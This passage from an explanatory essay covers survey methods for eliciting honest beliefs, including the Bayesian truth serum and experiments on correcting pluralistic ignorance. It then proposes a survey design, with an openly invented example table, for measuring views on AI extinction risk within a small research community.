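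In the two-worlds version of the Philadelphia question, "no" scores 0.42 for the first part and "yes" scores −0.20 (with natural logarithms). But respondents don't know which world they are in. Someone who leans towards yes expects to score 0.02 for saying yes and −0.33 for saying no. Someone who leans towards no expects 0.17 for saying no and −0.12 for saying yes. Under the truth serum, both expect to do best by telling the truth because of ordinary projection, the tendency of people who hold a view to expect it to be more common than others do.

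The proof assumes that there are many respondents, that they share the same starting beliefs, and that those who give the same answer have the same evidence. It also assumes that everyone else is honest, since a group that coordinates its lies can earn just as much. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes, citing Prelec's paper, that the reward for honesty shrinks towards zero when people give the same answer for different reasons, or when they already know how common each answer is. So a community that publishes its results every year would gradually weaken the truth serum in later surveys.

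*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such mechanisms and concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. Most respondents can't follow the formulas, so nearly all tests of the Bayesian truth serum just told people that honesty would earn them the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method".

The intimidation works quite well. In one experiment, people donating real money gave 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. Among those who answered hypothetically but were told that honesty paid, the figure was 47%. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used a similar message in a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, with donations to charity as the reward. The share who admitted falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, and the share who admitted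 reporting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it rose from 27% to 35%.

But as Lehmann points out, the promise that honest answers earn the highest reward may be false, since it holds only if the assumptions do. An organiser who needs the same 200 people to trust next year's survey would be unwise to make it. A prize for predicting colleagues' answers is easier to defend, because the organiser can check the predictions against the survey results.

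### What happens when people learn the real figures

Deborah Prentice and Christine Schroeder tested whether telling students about pluralistic ignorance would change how much they drank. New students discussed either how their peers overestimate one another's comfort with drinking or how to make responsible decisions as individuals. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second. Other results suggested that the first discussion had worked by weakening the pressure to follow the drinking norm, not just by correcting students' estimates of it. The students reported their own drinking, so some may have understated it.

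Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) ran a stronger test in Saudi Arabia. They gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same neighbourhoods, and privately asked them whether women should be able to work outside the home. Of these men, 87% agreed, but around three-quarters underestimated support within their own group. The researchers then told a random half the true figure.

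Months after the correction, the men who had heard the figure still gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support than the men who had not. They had also been more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service on the day of the correction (32% against 23%). Three to five months later, more of their wives had applied for a job outside the home (16% against 6%) and more had been to an interview (6% against 1%). Slightly more were working outside the home (9% against 7%), but that difference could be due to chance.

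These men already supported women's work and seem to have held back because of what they thought others would say. A researcher who privately doubts a popular programme is in a similar position, and might speak up after learning that half her colleagues share her doubts. A researcher who is quiet because she is busy probably won't speak up on learning this.

Large campaigns have done worse. Many American colleges put up posters with messages such as "most students have 0 to 4 drinks when they party". A national comparison by Henry Wechsler and colleagues in 2003 found no drop in drinking at colleges that ran such campaigns. William DeJong and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 18 colleges, in which students at the campaign colleges gave lower estimates of other students' drinking and drank less themselves. A second trial by the same team did not reproduce the result. A 2015 Cochrane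 review of 70 studies, which also covered personal feedback, found effects on drinking too small to matter. Some students didn't believe the posters, partly because their own friends drank more than the posters claimed.

In a 2022 review of research on misperceptions, Bursztyn and David Yang found that corrections generally make people's beliefs about others more accurate. The corrections change behaviour only sometimes, and often only in the short term. More accurate beliefs may be enough for a research community, since the aim is to know what colleagues think, not to change how they act.

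### A survey for a community of 200

Survey organisers first have to decide who counts as a member of the community. They could include everyone who works on the subject at a set of named organisations or has a current grant for it, and publish that definition before anyone answers. If the list has only 200 people, they should invite each one personally, because a forum post would reach only the people who read the forum.

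Missing answers matter more than random error here. If 120 people respond and 66 of them (55%) agree with a statement, support among all 200 could be anywhere from 33% to 73%, depending on the 80 who didn't reply. If 170 respond and 94 (also 55%) agree, the range narrows to 47% to 62%. Following up to get those 50 extra responses is therefore more useful than adding ten questions.

Anonymity is difficult in a group this small, because a job title and a city may be enough to identify someone. An outside organisation could send out single-use links, store names apart from answers and withhold results for any group of fewer than ten people. Respondents can still win prizes. In one of the tests by Prelec and colleagues, students put only a code on their answer sheets, and only the administrator who paid them knew whose code it was.

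For each topic, members would answer four questions in the same order every time:

1. Setting aside what other people think, what probability would you give that AI causes human extinction by 2100?
2. What probability do you give after taking everything into account, including other people's views?
3. What percentage of the 200 people on the list will give each range of answers to question 2 (under 1%, 1% to under 10%, 10% to under 50%, and 50% or more)?
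4. What percentage of AI researchers in general will give each range?

The first answer is the member's independent impression. If 70% of members answer at least 10% to the second question but only 45% do to the first, at least 25 percentage points of that support come from deference. The third and fourth questions ask for percentages that add up to 100, which avoids the vagueness of asking what "the community" believes.

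The organisers would put the same questions to a random sample of the wider field in the same month, changing only the wording that says who the respondents are. About 400 responses would give a margin of error of 5 points, before any bias in who replies. At the 15% response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, that would take about 2,700 invitations. Invented results might look like this:

| Group | Share who give at least 10% | Community's average guess | Wider field's average guess |
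|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Wider field | 40% | 25% | 30% |

The community and the field really do disagree about AI, by 30 points (70% versus 40%). But the community guesses 85% for itself and 25% for the field, and each guess is off by 15 points. Its members therefore imagine a 60-point gap, twice the real one, and so do people in the field. The community's selection ratio on this question is (70 ÷ 30) ÷ (40 ÷ 60) = 3.5, which a member could use to adjust her guesses on related questions.

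The organisers should then publish the complete distribution of independent impressions and predictions for both groups, along with the exact wording of the questions and the number of people who didn't answer. A headline such as "most of us think the risk is above 10%" would hide the 30% who don't. Everyone should get the results at the same time, so that each member knows the others have seen them.

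### Repeating it without breeding conformity

AE Studio proposed running such surveys regularly and likened them to calibration training, in which forecasters improve by repeatedly checking their predictions against results. Some questions should be new each year, because members could otherwise score well by remembering last year's figures without having become better judges of their colleagues.

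Published figures can also change what people think or do. In a 2007 experiment by Wesley Schultz and colleagues, Californian households learned how much electricity their neighbours used. Those who had used more than average cut down, but those who had used less began to use more. A researcher whose estimate is 1% may likewise raise it after seeing a median of 12%, and the community would lose an independent opinion. News of wide agreement can also make people complacent. Students in Hong Kong became less likely to join a protest after learning that more of their peers planned to go than they had thought.

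Collecting independent impressions before each release limits the damage but doesn't remove it, because members will remember earlier results. A community could measure the effect by giving the results to a random half of its members a month early and then asking everyone again. If guesses about others' views typically vary by about 20 points, two groups of 100 could detect an 8-point improvement in the average guess. Groups that size could detect conformity only if the share who hold a view shifted by about 20 points. The informed half would also have to keep the results secret for a month, which would be hard for people who share an office.
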